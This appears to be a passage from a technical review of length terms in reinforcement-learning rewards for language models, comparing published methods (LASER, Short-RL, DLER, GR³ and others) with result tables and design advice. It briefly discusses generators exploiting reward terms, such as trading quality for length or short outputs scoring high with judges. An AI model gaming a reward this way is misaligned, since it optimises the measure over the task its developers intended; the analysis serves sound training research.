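| Llama, Japanese | 29.8 | 28.6 | 54.1 | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| Gemma, English | 39.9 | 47.7 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma, Japanese | 28.9 | 28.4 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 43.4 |

Of the trained models, those trained with the binary band performed worst in every row and showed no improvement in Japanese. Their learning curves were also the least stable. Llama's English results by request type help explain why.

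| Request | Untrained | Binary | Plateau | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| About | 9.5 | 23.5 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| More than | 28.5 | 73.0 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| Between | 33.0 | 56.5 | 83.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| At most | 99.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 61.5 |

A binary band provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group misses. If every prompt had the average hit rate, a group of four would contain at least one hit 2% of the time for "exactly", 33% for "about" and 74% for "more than". The gains from the binary band follow the same order: 0.5, 14 and 44.5 percentage points. Larger groups would help, but even with 64 rollouts, only 27% of groups for "exactly" would contain a hit.

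The binary and plateau rewards are both flat inside the range, so comparing them isolates the effect of the plateau's slope outside it. For Llama in English, the plateau did about 20 points better. This is good evidence about tolerance bands when the generator starts mostly outside the range, but weak evidence about sanity bands, because nearly all outputs start inside one. The "at most" requests are the closest to a sanity band, and the binary band did about as well as the plateau on them.

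In the same row, the inner slope led Llama to exceed the maximum more often. Llama kept to the maximum 96.5% of the time with the plateau but only 56.5% with the linear reward. The reported averages imply that summaries over the maximum were between five and six words too long, and that the plateau's summaries stopped about 19 words short of the free margin, on average, while the linear reward's reached it. Fujikoshi and Okadome consider closeness to the limit desirable and favour the exponential reward, but the plateau would suit a hard limit better, such as a form that accepts at most 100 words.

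Smaller differences between the rewards mean little, because each result comes from a single training run. The plateau and linear formulas are identical for "exactly" and "about", yet their results differ by 3 and 5.5 points. The two formulas are also identical on paper for "between", but the gap there is 18 points. The code may not match the formula in that case, since the published scores under the two formulas differ when they should be the same. Training on the "at most" prompts may also have changed how the model handled the other requests.

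The experiment didn't include a task reward, so it can't show how the four forms would compete with a task reward. A judge model scored the English Llama summaries at 17.77 out of 20 before training, 17.71 after training with the binary band, and between 17.02 and 17.17 after training with the other rewards. The binary band preserved quality best, but it also changed length the least. Some summaries written after training contained new errors. One met a 60-word limit with 56 words, but it invented an age for a woman who had died while rafting and said her family was appealing against the verdict. According to the article, the convicted men could appeal.

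### A fixed target against the group's average

Once there is a task reward, the reference point seems to matter at least as much as the form. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, trained on 40,000 competition problems. Their own method, LASER, is the gated step reward from the first section. They compared it with three other terms. For a correct answer of length L, the total rewards are:

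- Step: 1.5 if L ≤ T, otherwise 1
- Group-relative penalty: 1 − α·σ((L − mean)/std)
- L1-Max: α(T − L) + δ, limited to between 0 and 1
- Truncation: 1 if L ≤ T, otherwise the reward for a failed answer

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) is the source of the group-relative penalty, ασ(z). Here z is the answer's length minus the mean length, divided by the standard deviation, both calculated from the correct answers to the same prompt. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The penalty is 0.5α for an answer of average length, 0.73α for one a standard deviation longer, and 0.27α for one a standard deviation shorter. Because α is below 1, a long correct answer still gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

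L1-Max is a variant of Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* that penalizes only overlong answers. The formula in the LASER paper has L − T, which would reward extra length, but the text describes a penalty, so the sign is corrected here. With α = 0.01, the reward falls from 1 to 0 within 100 tokens, so L1-Max is continuous but close to a step.

None of the four terms changes the reward for wrong answers, provided that truncation gives an overlong answer the same reward as any other failure. This makes the comparison more useful than most. The table lists accuracy, then tokens, for three runs of similar average length. The average also covers AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, two other sets of competition problems.

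| Length term | Four-benchmark average | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% / 10,177 | 83.9% / 5,042 | 28.9% / 15,956 |
| Step at 2,048 | 57.1% / 2,895 | 83.6% / 1,913 | 29.2% / 4,815 |
| Truncation at 8,192 | 55.3% / 2,915 | 81.8% / 1,795 | 24.8% / 4,465 |
| Group-relative, α = 0.2 | 54.7% / 3,085 | 78.1% / 1,135 | 28.1% / 5,628 |

The methods ranked in the same order when outputs were slightly longer. A step at 4,096 scored 58.7% with 3,636 tokens, truncation at 10,240 scored 56.7% with 3,489, and the group-relative penalty with α = 0.1 scored 55.1% with 3,402. Each figure comes from one training run, but the repeated order makes the ranking less likely to be due to chance.

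The group-relative penalty lost the most accuracy on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, where its outputs were 41% shorter than those of the step. On AIME, its outputs were longer than the step's and it scored nearly as well. A simple explanation is that the two rewards use different reference points. Under the step, a correct answer below 2,048 tokens gains nothing from further cuts. The group-relative penalty uses the group's average length, which falls as the answers get shorter, so some correct answers always count as too long. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also saw training accuracy fall at first under this penalty while the total reward rose.

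Truncation hurt results on AIME, where over 75% of the original model's outputs exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. It cut off more than 45% of outputs at the start of training. Under the step reward, a long correct answer would only have missed the bonus.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward's shape from that of its reference point, because it has no smooth penalty centred on a fixed target and no step at the group's average. L1-Max comes closest to the first of these, but it varies its target between prompts, its outputs were much shorter, and its rewards fluctuated badly in training when the maximum output length was 16,384. It scored 51.4% with 1,245 tokens when the target was 4,096, and 47.5% with 959 tokens when the target was 1,024. Truncation at 2,048 scored 45.5% with 943 tokens, so L1-Max did slightly better than truncation at about the same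 length. No step run had outputs short enough to compare with these.

The optimisers also differed. Arora and Zanette used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, while the LASER experiments used GRPO, which does. When α was raised from 0.05 to 0.4 in the LASER experiments, average length stayed between 2,629 and 3,402 tokens and showed no consistent trend. That is roughly what one would expect if dividing by the standard deviation cancels much of the weight's effect.

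Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model with their sigmoid length penalty for only about 100 steps. The trained model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy, 30% fewer on MATH with accuracy about one point lower, and about half as many on grade-school problems with similar accuracy, so the penalty can evidently work in a short run. *PACE* (2026) tested a similar penalty that used the lengths of all rollouts, including the wrong ones, and training accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps, which is later than a 100-step run would have ended.

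### Moving the step

A fixed target has its own weakness, since 2,048 tokens may be generous for one problem and impossible for another. Liu, Zhou and colleagues address this with LASER-D, which keeps the step but gives easy, medium and hard problems separate targets. It sorts problems by the share of rollouts that are correct, with boundaries at one third and two thirds. Every 20 training steps or so, it samples answers to about 500 problems and picks, for each class, the shortest target at which

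(share of answers that fit) × (minimum number of correct answers in that class) ≥ 1

With eight rollouts, the minimum is 6 for easy problems, 3 for medium ones and 1 for hard ones. An easy problem's target therefore has to be long enough for only a sixth of the answers, while a hard problem's has to be long enough for all of them. This explains why the targets for hard problems stayed close to the maximum of 16,384 tokens, so LASER-D puts almost no length pressure on them.

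Moving the targets, as LASER-D does, helped a little. In one comparison, LASER-D scored 57.5% with 2,862 tokens, while the ordinary step reward scored 57.1% with 2,895. In another, LASER-D scored 60.3% with 3,520 tokens and the step reward scored 58.7% with 3,636. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LASER-D scored 75.4% with 3,315 tokens, while truncation scored 72.2% with 3,598. The monitoring added 3.5% to the computation.

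### The Kimi reward from the first step

The Kimi k1.5 reward is linear in length, but its scale depends on the group:

S = 0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, and a wrong answer gets S only if S is negative. S always runs from 0.5 to −0.5, whether the lengths differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. The Kimi team first trained without this reward and added it later, because using it early interfered with learning.

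Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, applied a length reward from the beginning of training. On logic puzzles, they tried weights of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and outputs quickly became very short. On mathematics, they followed the DeepScaleR recipe with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and a weight of 1. By the end, the model produced 9 tokens per answer and scored 0% on all five benchmarks. With two other mathematics recipes, answers shrank to 8 and 9 tokens, and accuracy was at or near zero.

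The treatment of wrong answers helps explain this. When every answer in a group is wrong, an ungated length penalty reinforces the shorter ones (see the previous section). Once answers become too short to solve any problem, the model earns no correctness reward that could push it back toward longer reasoning.

Within-group normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The logic runs used REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch, so a weight of 0.01 should have had a much weaker effect than a weight of 1.

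Early use doesn't always end this way. *SLAT* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with several length terms under the same GRPO recipe. The Kimi-style reward scored 45.7% with 617 tokens, truncation 46.2% with 923, and Arora and Zanette's penalty 43.9% with 515. Of the 2026 comparisons, this comes closest to varying only the length term, but it can't show which term is most efficient because accuracy rose with output length across these three results.

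### How much a neutral zone explains

Yuan and colleagues propose a repaired version of the Kimi reward called Short-RL. It has three changes:

1. Only correct answers get a length reward, and L_min and L_max are taken from correct answers.
2. Any correct answer within a set distance τ of the shortest one gets the full 0.5. This is the neutral zone.
3. The length reward switches off whenever the batch's accuracy is more than a set amount below its best so far, usually five points.

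If the correct answers range from 600 to 1,600 tokens and τ is 200, every answer up to 800 tokens gets 0.5. At 801 tokens, just outside this neutral zone, the reward steps down to 0.30, then falls linearly to −0.5 at 1,600 tokens. If all the correct answers are within 200 tokens of each other, they get the same reward, so it no longer favors shorter ones. The original Kimi reward favors shorter answers unless all lengths are equal.

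With the DeepScaleR recipe, Short-RL reached 47.99% accuracy with 1,700 tokens, while training without a length term reached 47.17% with 3,072. The gain in accuracy is too small to matter, but the responses were about 45% shorter. On the logic puzzles, Short-RL raised accuracy from 79% to 93% and cut length from 2,632 tokens to 535.

In ablations on the logic puzzles, good performance depended on both the accuracy switch and the neutral zone, which makes the reward more like a band. With gating and the neutral zone but no accuracy switch, performance was unstable. With gating and the switch but no neutral zone (τ = 0), outputs were shorter and accuracy was worse. Raising τ to 100 restored good performance, and results were similar at 200 and 300.

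The change from 0 to 100 is the closest this work comes to a controlled test of a flat segment. The flat segment helped, but it also reduced the overall pressure on length, so a weaker linear reward might have produced some of the same benefit. No run used the neutral zone without gating, so there is no evidence that the zone alone would have prevented the collapse to 9 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues also compared two reference points for length, the fixed limit in ThinkPrune and the group-relative one in Arora and Zanette's penalty. The original ThinkPrune lowers its limit from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048, starting each stage from the previous stage's model. Yuan and colleagues instead used one limit per experiment, chosen to give outputs about as long as Short-RL's. With the DeepScaleR recipe, ThinkPrune scored 45.75% using 1,621 tokens, and the group-relative penalty scored 35.49%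 using 1,537. ThinkPrune scored higher in all four experiments, by about 3 to 10 points.

This agrees with the LASER results, though we can't tell from it whether a sudden drop in reward works better than a gradual one. Yuan and colleagues describe ThinkPrune's reward as a cosine, while the LASER paper describes it as truncation.

Short-RL complicates the case for fixed targets because it measures length from the group's shortest correct answer and still beat ThinkPrune in all four experiments. Like the step reward and truncation, it has a range of lengths within which a shorter answer earns no extra reward. Having that range may matter more than having a fixed reference point.

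Correctness gating isn't available for stories, but Li and colleagues regard multiplying the reward by a length factor as a continuous version of it. When they added the length term instead, outputs shortened rapidly at every weight they tried, and performance suffered badly. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their method for creative writing, where shorter outputs may not be better.

### The case for plain truncation

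In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of length term matters little. They give zero reward to any output over 4,000 tokens and attribute earlier losses of accuracy to three faults in the optimiser.

The first problem is that the advantages are noisy. In a batch of 512 questions with 16 rollouts each, the average variance within a prompt was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. The proposed fix is to subtract the group mean, as GRPO does, but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On AIME 2024, this scored about three points higher than ordinary GRPO with about the same number of tokens.

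The experiment is more convincing than the paper's proof, which is meant to show that higher variance makes GRPO's advantages more biased. The proof's last step depends on the average of one over the standard deviation rising with the variance, when it actually falls.

The second fault is clipping, which affected only about 1% of tokens. But these included many words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When clipping blocks updates that would make such words more likely, the generator explores less. The remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and leave the lower one at 0.2.

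The third is a shortage of useful groups. At the start, all 16 rollouts earned zero reward for nearly half the prompts, mostly because every rollout was too long. Later, all 16 succeeded for almost 40% of prompts. Like *DAPO*, the recipe discards both kinds of group and samples replacements. Without this filter, outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they first became shorter and then grew towards the limit.

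*DLER* attributes the unused allowance to overfitting to easy prompts, but groups with identical rewards produce almost no update. The filter probably helps by filling the batch with harder problems that the generator sometimes solves.

With all three remedies, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 69.7%, while its outputs shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 56.7%, and its outputs shrank from 10,499 tokens to 2,466. Giving easier problems a limit of 2,000 tokens shortened outputs by roughly another tenth without much change in accuracy.

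The most relevant experiment keeps this recipe and changes the length term. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared truncation with LASER's step reward, L1-Max and a cosine penalty, all with a target of 4,000 tokens. None consistently produced outputs that were both shorter and more accurate than the others. Changing the term moved the generator to a different point on the same trade-off between accuracy and length. The step reward also did better with this recipe than in the models the LASER researchers released. Training with truncation took the least compute, because generation could stop at 4,000 tokens.

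This is strong evidence that the details of a length term's shape matter less than they appeared to in the LASER experiments, which had the higher clipping limit but neither of the other two remedies. All four terms in the test have a fixed target, so the results don't show that every length term is equally good. The test leaves out a linear penalty on every token, the Kimi reward, and Arora and Zanette's penalty. The last two did worst elsewhere.

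The recipe doesn't always preserve accuracy either. When Liu, Dong and colleagues applied it to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 6,000 tokens, AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspect that the public training problems were too easy for that model. When they took only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original model, accuracy returned to 66.7%. Average length was then 3,237 tokens, compared with 2,735 for the fully trained model and 5,996 for the original.

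Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, also favour hard limits. They put three problems in one prompt, with a shared limit of 5,120 tokens and no other length term. Training stayed stable, whereas explicit length penalties drove accuracy to zero. They conclude that constraints are fundamentally better than penalties, but this goes too far because their method also changes the task. When their 1.5-billion-parameter model later solved problems one at a time, it used 40% to 63% fewer tokens. Accuracy rose on three benchmarks but fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 and from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500.

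The maximum output length can also interfere with comparisons between other reward terms. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) suggests that training with a short maximum may itself push a generator toward short outputs, whatever the length reward. Results for a linear penalty tested with a maximum of 4,000 tokens may therefore reflect both the penalty and truncation, so any term compared with it needs to be tested with the same maximum.

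### Results side by side

The table lists the reasoning results. Accuracy is comparable only within an experiment, because the generators and benchmarks differ between experiments. "Gated" means that length doesn't affect the reward of a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Length term | Form | Gated | Reference point | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER, 1.5B | Step at 2,048 | Step | Yes | Fixed | 57.1% | 2,895 |
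| LASER, 1.5B | Truncation at 8,192 | Cliff | Yes | Fixed | 55.3% | 2,915 |
| LASER, 1.5B | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | Sigmoid | Yes | Average correct answer | 54.7% | 3,085 |
| LASER, 1.5B | L1-Max at 4,096 | Slope of 100 tokens | Yes | Fixed for each prompt | 51.4% | 1,245 |
| Short-RL, 1.5B | None | – | – | – | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Short-RL, 1.5B | Kimi k1.5 | Linear | No | Shortest and longest rollout | 0.0% | 9 |
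| Short-RL, 1.5B | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | Sigmoid | Yes | Average correct answer | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| Short-RL, 1.5B | ThinkPrune at 2,500 | Cosine or cliff | Yes | Fixed | 45.8% | 1,621 |
| Short-RL, 1.5B | Short-RL | Flat, step, then slope | Yes | Shortest correct answer | 48.0% | 1,700 |
| SLAT, 7B | Truncation | Cliff | Yes | Fixed | 46.2% | 923 |
| SLAT, 7B | Kimi k1.5 | Linear | No | Shortest and longest rollout | 45.7% | 617 |
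| SLAT, 7B | Arora and Zanette | Sigmoid | Yes | Average correct answer | 43.9% | 515 |
| DLER, 7B | Before training | – | – | – | 68.0% | 7,747 |
| DLER, 7B | Truncation at 4,000 | Cliff | Yes | Fixed | 69.7% | 2,405 |

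## Writing the length term: limits, slopes, weights and conditions

A trainer using a length term must choose its limits, how the reward changes outside them, how to combine the term with the task reward, and how much weight to give it. The limits come first because the other numbers depend on them.

### Limits from acceptable texts

When prompts don't mention length, the trainer can collect a few hundred texts they would accept, measure their lengths in the unit readers use, and set the limits well outside nearly all of those lengths. For a sanity band, half the length of the shortest text and twice that of the longest are reasonable starting limits. The trainer can then sample the starting generator to find the share of its outputs that fall inside the band. If the share is 1%, most groups of 16 will have no output inside the band, so the term needs wider limits or slopes.

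The texts in a collection can span a narrower range of lengths than readers would accept. The 1,388 stories that Rajendhran and colleagues trained on run from 1,000 to 3,996 words, with a median of 2,299, because the researchers selected stories within a range of lengths. Limits copied from this collection would rule out a good 600-word story.

A single pair of limits also suits only one kind of prompt. A trainer can give each type of prompt its own limits. For problems with checkable answers, the trainer can instead adjust the limits to difficulty, as LASER-D does.

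### Limits from the request

If the prompt asks for a length, the band can be a percentage either side of it. Percentages alone give short requests very little room and long ones too much, so Rajendhran and colleagues set a minimum and maximum in words for each side. Their band extends 15% below the requested length, within limits of 350 and 1,000 words, and 25% above it, within limits of 600 and 1,500 words.

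For a 2,000-word story, the percentages give 300 and 500 words. Both are below their minimums, so the tolerances become 350 and 600 words. The band therefore runs from 1,650 to 2,600 words. For a 10,000-word story, both maximums apply and the band runs from 9,000 to 11,500 words.

With a and b as the edges of the band, the length penalty under the default settings is

P = 0 if a ≤ L ≤ b; 1 − L/a if L < a; min(1, L/b − 1) if L > b

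A 1,200-word story gets a penalty of 1 − 1,200/1,650 = 0.27, and a 3,000-word story gets 3,000/2,600 − 1 = 0.15. The penalty has a weight of 0.8, so the stories lose 0.22 and 0.12 in reward. If the trainer sets a maximum length above b, the penalty rises linearly from 0 at b to 1 at that maximum. With a maximum of 4,000 words, the 3,000-word story would get a penalty of 0.29 before weighting.

Two pass/fail checks supplement this graded penalty. An output under 150 words loses a further 1.0 and gets no reward for quality. An output also gets no reward for quality if P is above 0.80, which for this request means a story under 330 words or over 4,680. These checks are in effect a sanity band, and they allow the graded penalty to stay mild near the target band without letting a reward for quality make up for an extreme length.

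The total reward still varies with length inside the band, because everything else is multiplied by √(L/target), which has a minimum of 0.15 and no stated maximum. Rajendhran and colleagues added this factor because short stories scored too high, since they gave the judge fewer sentences to find fault with. They chose a square root because a dominant length penalty had often destabilized training. The table shows the total reward for a 2,000-word request when the judge gives the story 0.5 and there is no repetition.

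| Words | Length penalty P | Does quality count? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | No | −0.39 |
| 1,200 | 0.27 | Yes | 0.22 |
| 1,650 | 0 | Yes | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 2,600 | 0 | Yes | 0.57 |
| 3,000 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.46 |
| 5,000 | 0.92 | No | −1.17 |

Inside the band, the factor acts as a length bonus, since a story at the upper edge earns about a quarter more than an equally good one at the lower edge. Without the factor, the 100-word output would have a larger total penalty than the 5,000-word story. The factor cuts the 100-word output's penalty to less than a quarter and increases the 5,000-word story's, so a fragment scores better than a complete story that is much too long. Limiting the factor to 1 and applying it only to the quality reward would remove both effects.

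On average, the trained generator's stories were shorter than the band's upper edge. For requests of 1,000 to 4,000 words, they averaged 0.99 of the requested length, compared with 1.09 for the starting model. For requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, longer than anything in training, they averaged 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the starting model. Rajendhran and colleagues trained with a single seed and didn't test the parts of the reward separately, so their results don't show whether the band caused these changes.

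Requests come in many wordings, and the reward program needs numbers. In 2023, *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* used a small classifier to read a minimum and a maximum from each prompt. It made no errors, even on templates withheld from its training, though real users also write things like "about a page". The reward for a "between" request was

−max(0, a − L) − max(0, L − b)

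The reward is zero inside the range and loses one point per token outside it. The researchers first trained their models on example summaries paired with length instructions, then compared using the reward for reinforcement learning with using it to pick the best of eight sampled outputs. After the supervised training alone, a 124-million-parameter model's "between" summaries missed their range by an average of 5.8 tokens. Adding reinforcement learning reduced this to 4.5, choosing from eight samples reduced it to 1.2, and doing both reduced it to 1.1. For "more than" requests, reinforcement learning helped much more, reducing the average miss from 41.9 tokens to 13.8. Choosing from samples reduced it to 23.1, and doing both reduced it to 6.0. Choosing among samples may therefore be enough if the generator already lands in the requested range often.

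An exact target penalizes every deviation in length, so its weight needs more care. In *L1*, a correct answer earns 1 and each token of deviation from the target subtracts 0.0003, so a correct answer that misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer of exactly the right length. With targets from 100 to 4,000 tokens, this could happen only at the extremes. A weight ten times higher would have lowered the break-even point to 333 tokens, and length would routinely have outweighed correctness.

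Aggarwal and Welleck report average lengths within about 3% of the target on mathematics, the subject they trained on, and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. Their measure subtracts the target from the average length, so answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short, and individual misses can be larger. The weaker control on other subjects is a reason to train on every kind of task for which users will request lengths.

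In L1-Max, their version for maximum lengths, a correct answer exactly at the maximum earns only 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8. The reward therefore keeps rising as answers get shorter, even well below the maximum. Aggarwal and Welleck wanted this because it let the model use fewer tokens on easy problems, but it would be wrong for a user who just wants a story to fit on two pages.

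*INTELLECT-2* uses a handful of fixed targets instead of *L1*'s thousands of possible ones. This gives the generator more practice at each target and suits a product with settings such as short, medium and long, but it gives less practice at lengths in between. Volunteers' computers generated the rollouts for *INTELLECT-2*, and a volunteer could save computing time by ending an output early. The system therefore accepts an output only if it reached the maximum length or ended with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. Ordinary training needs only a simpler check, because the one output it has to exclude is one that the length limit cut off, which shouldn't earn a band reward even if its word count is right.

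### Limits from a reference text

Some tasks have no stated length but do have a human text for each prompt. Rajendhran and colleagues fall back on the length of the human-written story when the prompt has no request. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, the reference is always the reply that the real person wrote. With r as the generated length divided by the real length, the penalty is

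min(w_short · max(0, (r_min − r)/r_min) + w_long · max(0, (r − r_max)/r_max), cap)

| Setting | Permitted ratio | w_short | w_long | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the real Reddit comment has 50 words, a generated comment of 40 to 55 words gets no length penalty. A 20-word comment is halfway from the lower edge to zero, so its penalty is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.23. A 100-word comment is 82% above the upper edge, so its penalty is 0.15 × 0.82 = 0.12. Per word, the penalty for being too short is about four times the penalty for being too long. Since the generator writes without access to the real comment, this imbalance makes it safer to err on the long side.

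The cap keeps the length penalty in proportion to the task reward. For that reward, a judge compares the generated reply with the real one on a scale of 1 to 7, and each point is worth a sixth, or about 0.17. The length penalty can therefore subtract the equivalent of at most 1.5 points on the judge's scale for Reddit and 2.4 for conversations. But the penalty stops growing at the cap, so runaway replies need a separate limit. A Reddit comment about three times the real length already gets the full 0.25 penalty, the same as one ten times the real length.

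The researchers set these numbers after looking at what the model wrote before reinforcement learning. This is sensible because if the band excluded most of those replies, the length penalty would dominate training from the first step. However, a band set by ratios becomes too narrow when the reference is very short. If the real comment is two words, the Reddit band runs from 1.6 to 2.2 words, so only a two-word reply avoids the penalty. A minimum tolerance of a few words, like the minimums in the story recipe, would fix this.

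### Upper limits only

If outputs are never too short, only the top end needs a term. The ramp in *DAPO* and *Magistral*, known as the soft overlong penalty, has a maximum length T and a warning zone of W tokens below it:

S = 0 if L ≤ T − W; (T − W − L)/W if T − W < L ≤ T; −1 if L > T

With *DAPO*'s settings, T is 20,480 and W is 4,096, so an output of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the warning zone and loses 0.5. The slope encourages finishing before the limit and distinguishes an output that barely overran from one that finished comfortably.

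The −1 penalty is used with a task reward that runs from −1 to +1. If it were added at full weight to a story judge's score between 0 and 1, an excellent story scoring 0.85 would drop to −0.15, below the worst story of acceptable length. For such a judge, a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 would keep the penalty in proportion to ordinary differences in quality, and a hard length limit could handle endless text.

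The alternative, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off rollouts out of the update because a solution may have been going well when it hit the limit, and penalizing it would train the model against sound reasoning. This is a fair argument for any single rollout, but over many rollouts filtering removes the only training signal to finish within the limit.

Suppose three rollouts solve a problem and a fourth repeats itself until it hits the limit. If the fourth is filtered out, the remaining rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing from the group. With the overlong penalty, each correct rollout gets 1, while the repetitive one gets −1 for failing and another −1 for length. Group normalisation turns these rewards into advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, so the update discourages the repetition. If many sound solutions are hitting the limit, raising it is better than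 filtering. If the computing budget doesn't allow that, a trainer can filter for a while but should track the share of cut-off outputs, since the reward won't keep it from growing.

### Adding, gating or multiplying

Addition, R = C + λS, lets quality and length substitute for each other at a fixed rate. With λ = 0.1, a story that moves from outside a band to inside it can lose up to 0.1 in quality score without lowering its total reward. Li and colleagues argue against addition because this substitution creates a second objective that a generator can pursue without doing the task, which would explain why additive penalties did damage in their runs.

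Correctness gating blocks the worst version of this trade, because a wrong answer can't earn anything by changing length. It needs a checker, however, so Li and colleagues multiply instead. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR³, uses

R = C · 1/(1 + α·L/L̄)

where L̄ is the group's average length and α sets the strength. To see how quality and length interact, write S for the length factor. The total's difference from the group mean is then

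C·S − mean(C·S) = C·(S − mean S) + mean S·(C − mean C) − cov(C, S)

The first term multiplies the length difference by C, so the same saving in length counts nine times as much for an answer with C = 0.9 as for one with C = 0.1. When the two are added instead, the saving counts the same for both answers.

When scores are graded, a model can still trade task reward for brevity even if the length term multiplies the task reward. If the group's average length stays fixed, an answer half that long can lose a share of its task reward equal to 1 − (1 + α/2)/(1 + α) and still break even. The table lists this share beside the results of the α sweep on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with each result given as accuracy, then mean tokens.

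| α | Task reward a half-length answer can lose | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length factor | – | 39.6% / 13,054 | 85.6% / 7,138 |
| 0.10 | 4.5% | 43.2% / 10,759 | 88.2% / 3,419 |
| 0.20 | 8.3% | 45.1% / 10,174 | 88.9% / 2,838 |
| 0.33 | 12.4% | 45.2% / 8,381 | 89.3% / 2,214 |
| 0.50 | 16.7% | 40.5% / 7,923 | 87.1% / 1,705 |
| 1.00 | 25.0% | 34.9% / 6,316 | 83.0% / 848 |

Accuracy is nearly level from α = 0.10 to 0.33 and falls after that. At α = 1, the model did worse on both benchmarks than ordinary GRPO, so a multiplying term can also penalize length too heavily. But it usefully limits how much a short answer can gain. Even an answer of almost no length gains at most a factor of 1 + α over one of average length, so at α = 0.33 it can't earn the higher reward with less than 75% of the other answer's task reward.

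These results complicate the earlier finding that group averages make poor reference points. GR³ compares every answer with the group's average length, yet it beat truncation at 4,000 and at 8,000 tokens on both benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute the problem with Arora and Zanette's penalty to its division by the standard deviation of lengths. Answers to easy problems have similar lengths, so the standard deviation is very small and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. The average length doesn't approach zero when the lengths are similar.

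To choose α, Li and colleagues imagine an answer with the group's highest task reward and its average length, and require that its advantage not be negative. They measure how often real groups meet this condition during a short trial at the start of training, and take the largest α for which groups meet it at least 99.9% of the time. The condition can't hold when all answers have the top reward but differ in length, so they discard such groups. For example, with α = 0.33 and two correct answers of 500 and 1,500 tokens, the factors are 0.858 and 0.669, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would get 0.752, which is below their mean of 0.764.

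For chat, the chosen α was only 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics. Doubling an answer's length from the average then lowers its reward by about 0.1%, but the effect was still large. On a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model started at 77.2 with 1,171 tokens. It scored 90.6 with 2,343 tokens after ordinary GRPO and 92.8 with 1,178 tokens after GR³. A likely reason is that scores for chat answers are close together within a group, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies a tiny length effect. An α copied from a mathematics recipe could therefore do serious harm in training for chat or stories.

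Multiplication also requires task rewards that are never negative. Many reward models give negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by a smaller factor raises it. With α = 0.33, an answer with a score of −2 gets −1.50 at average length and −1.20 at twice that length, so training would encourage longer bad answers. The factor in the story recipe causes a related problem by shrinking the penalties for short failures. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the result through a sigmoid, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

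### Gating without a correct answer

For chat, Li and colleagues used a minimum quality score in place of correctness, applying a length penalty only to answers above that threshold. At every threshold they tried, the task reward ended below that of ordinary GRPO and outputs became shorter than the starting model's. They attribute this to the sudden change at the threshold.

Whether crossing the threshold raises or lowers the reward probably matters as well. In mathematics, an answer that becomes correct gains a full point and then loses a little of it for length. With graded scores, an answer that improves from just below the threshold to just above it gains almost nothing and now incurs the length penalty. At α = 0.33, an answer of average length would lose 0.25 by crossing the threshold. The loss is tiny at the chat setting, but it can still determine the advantages when scores nearly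 tie.

A bonus gives the opposite incentive. If only stories above the threshold can earn the band reward, crossing the threshold raises the total reward. Li and colleagues tested only gated penalties, so their result isn't evidence against a bonus. The remaining weakness is that the score is noisy, so a story near the threshold might get the bonus on one reading and lose it on the next. Phasing the bonus in over a range of scores reduces this problem.

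### A worked specification

The specification below is for a generator that writes stories on request. A judge gives each story a score C from 0 to 1. The example request is for 800 words.

1. Count the words of the story alone, leaving out any reasoning before it.
2. Set the total reward to 0 if the story has fewer than 150 or more than 4,000 words, or if it was cut off before it ended.
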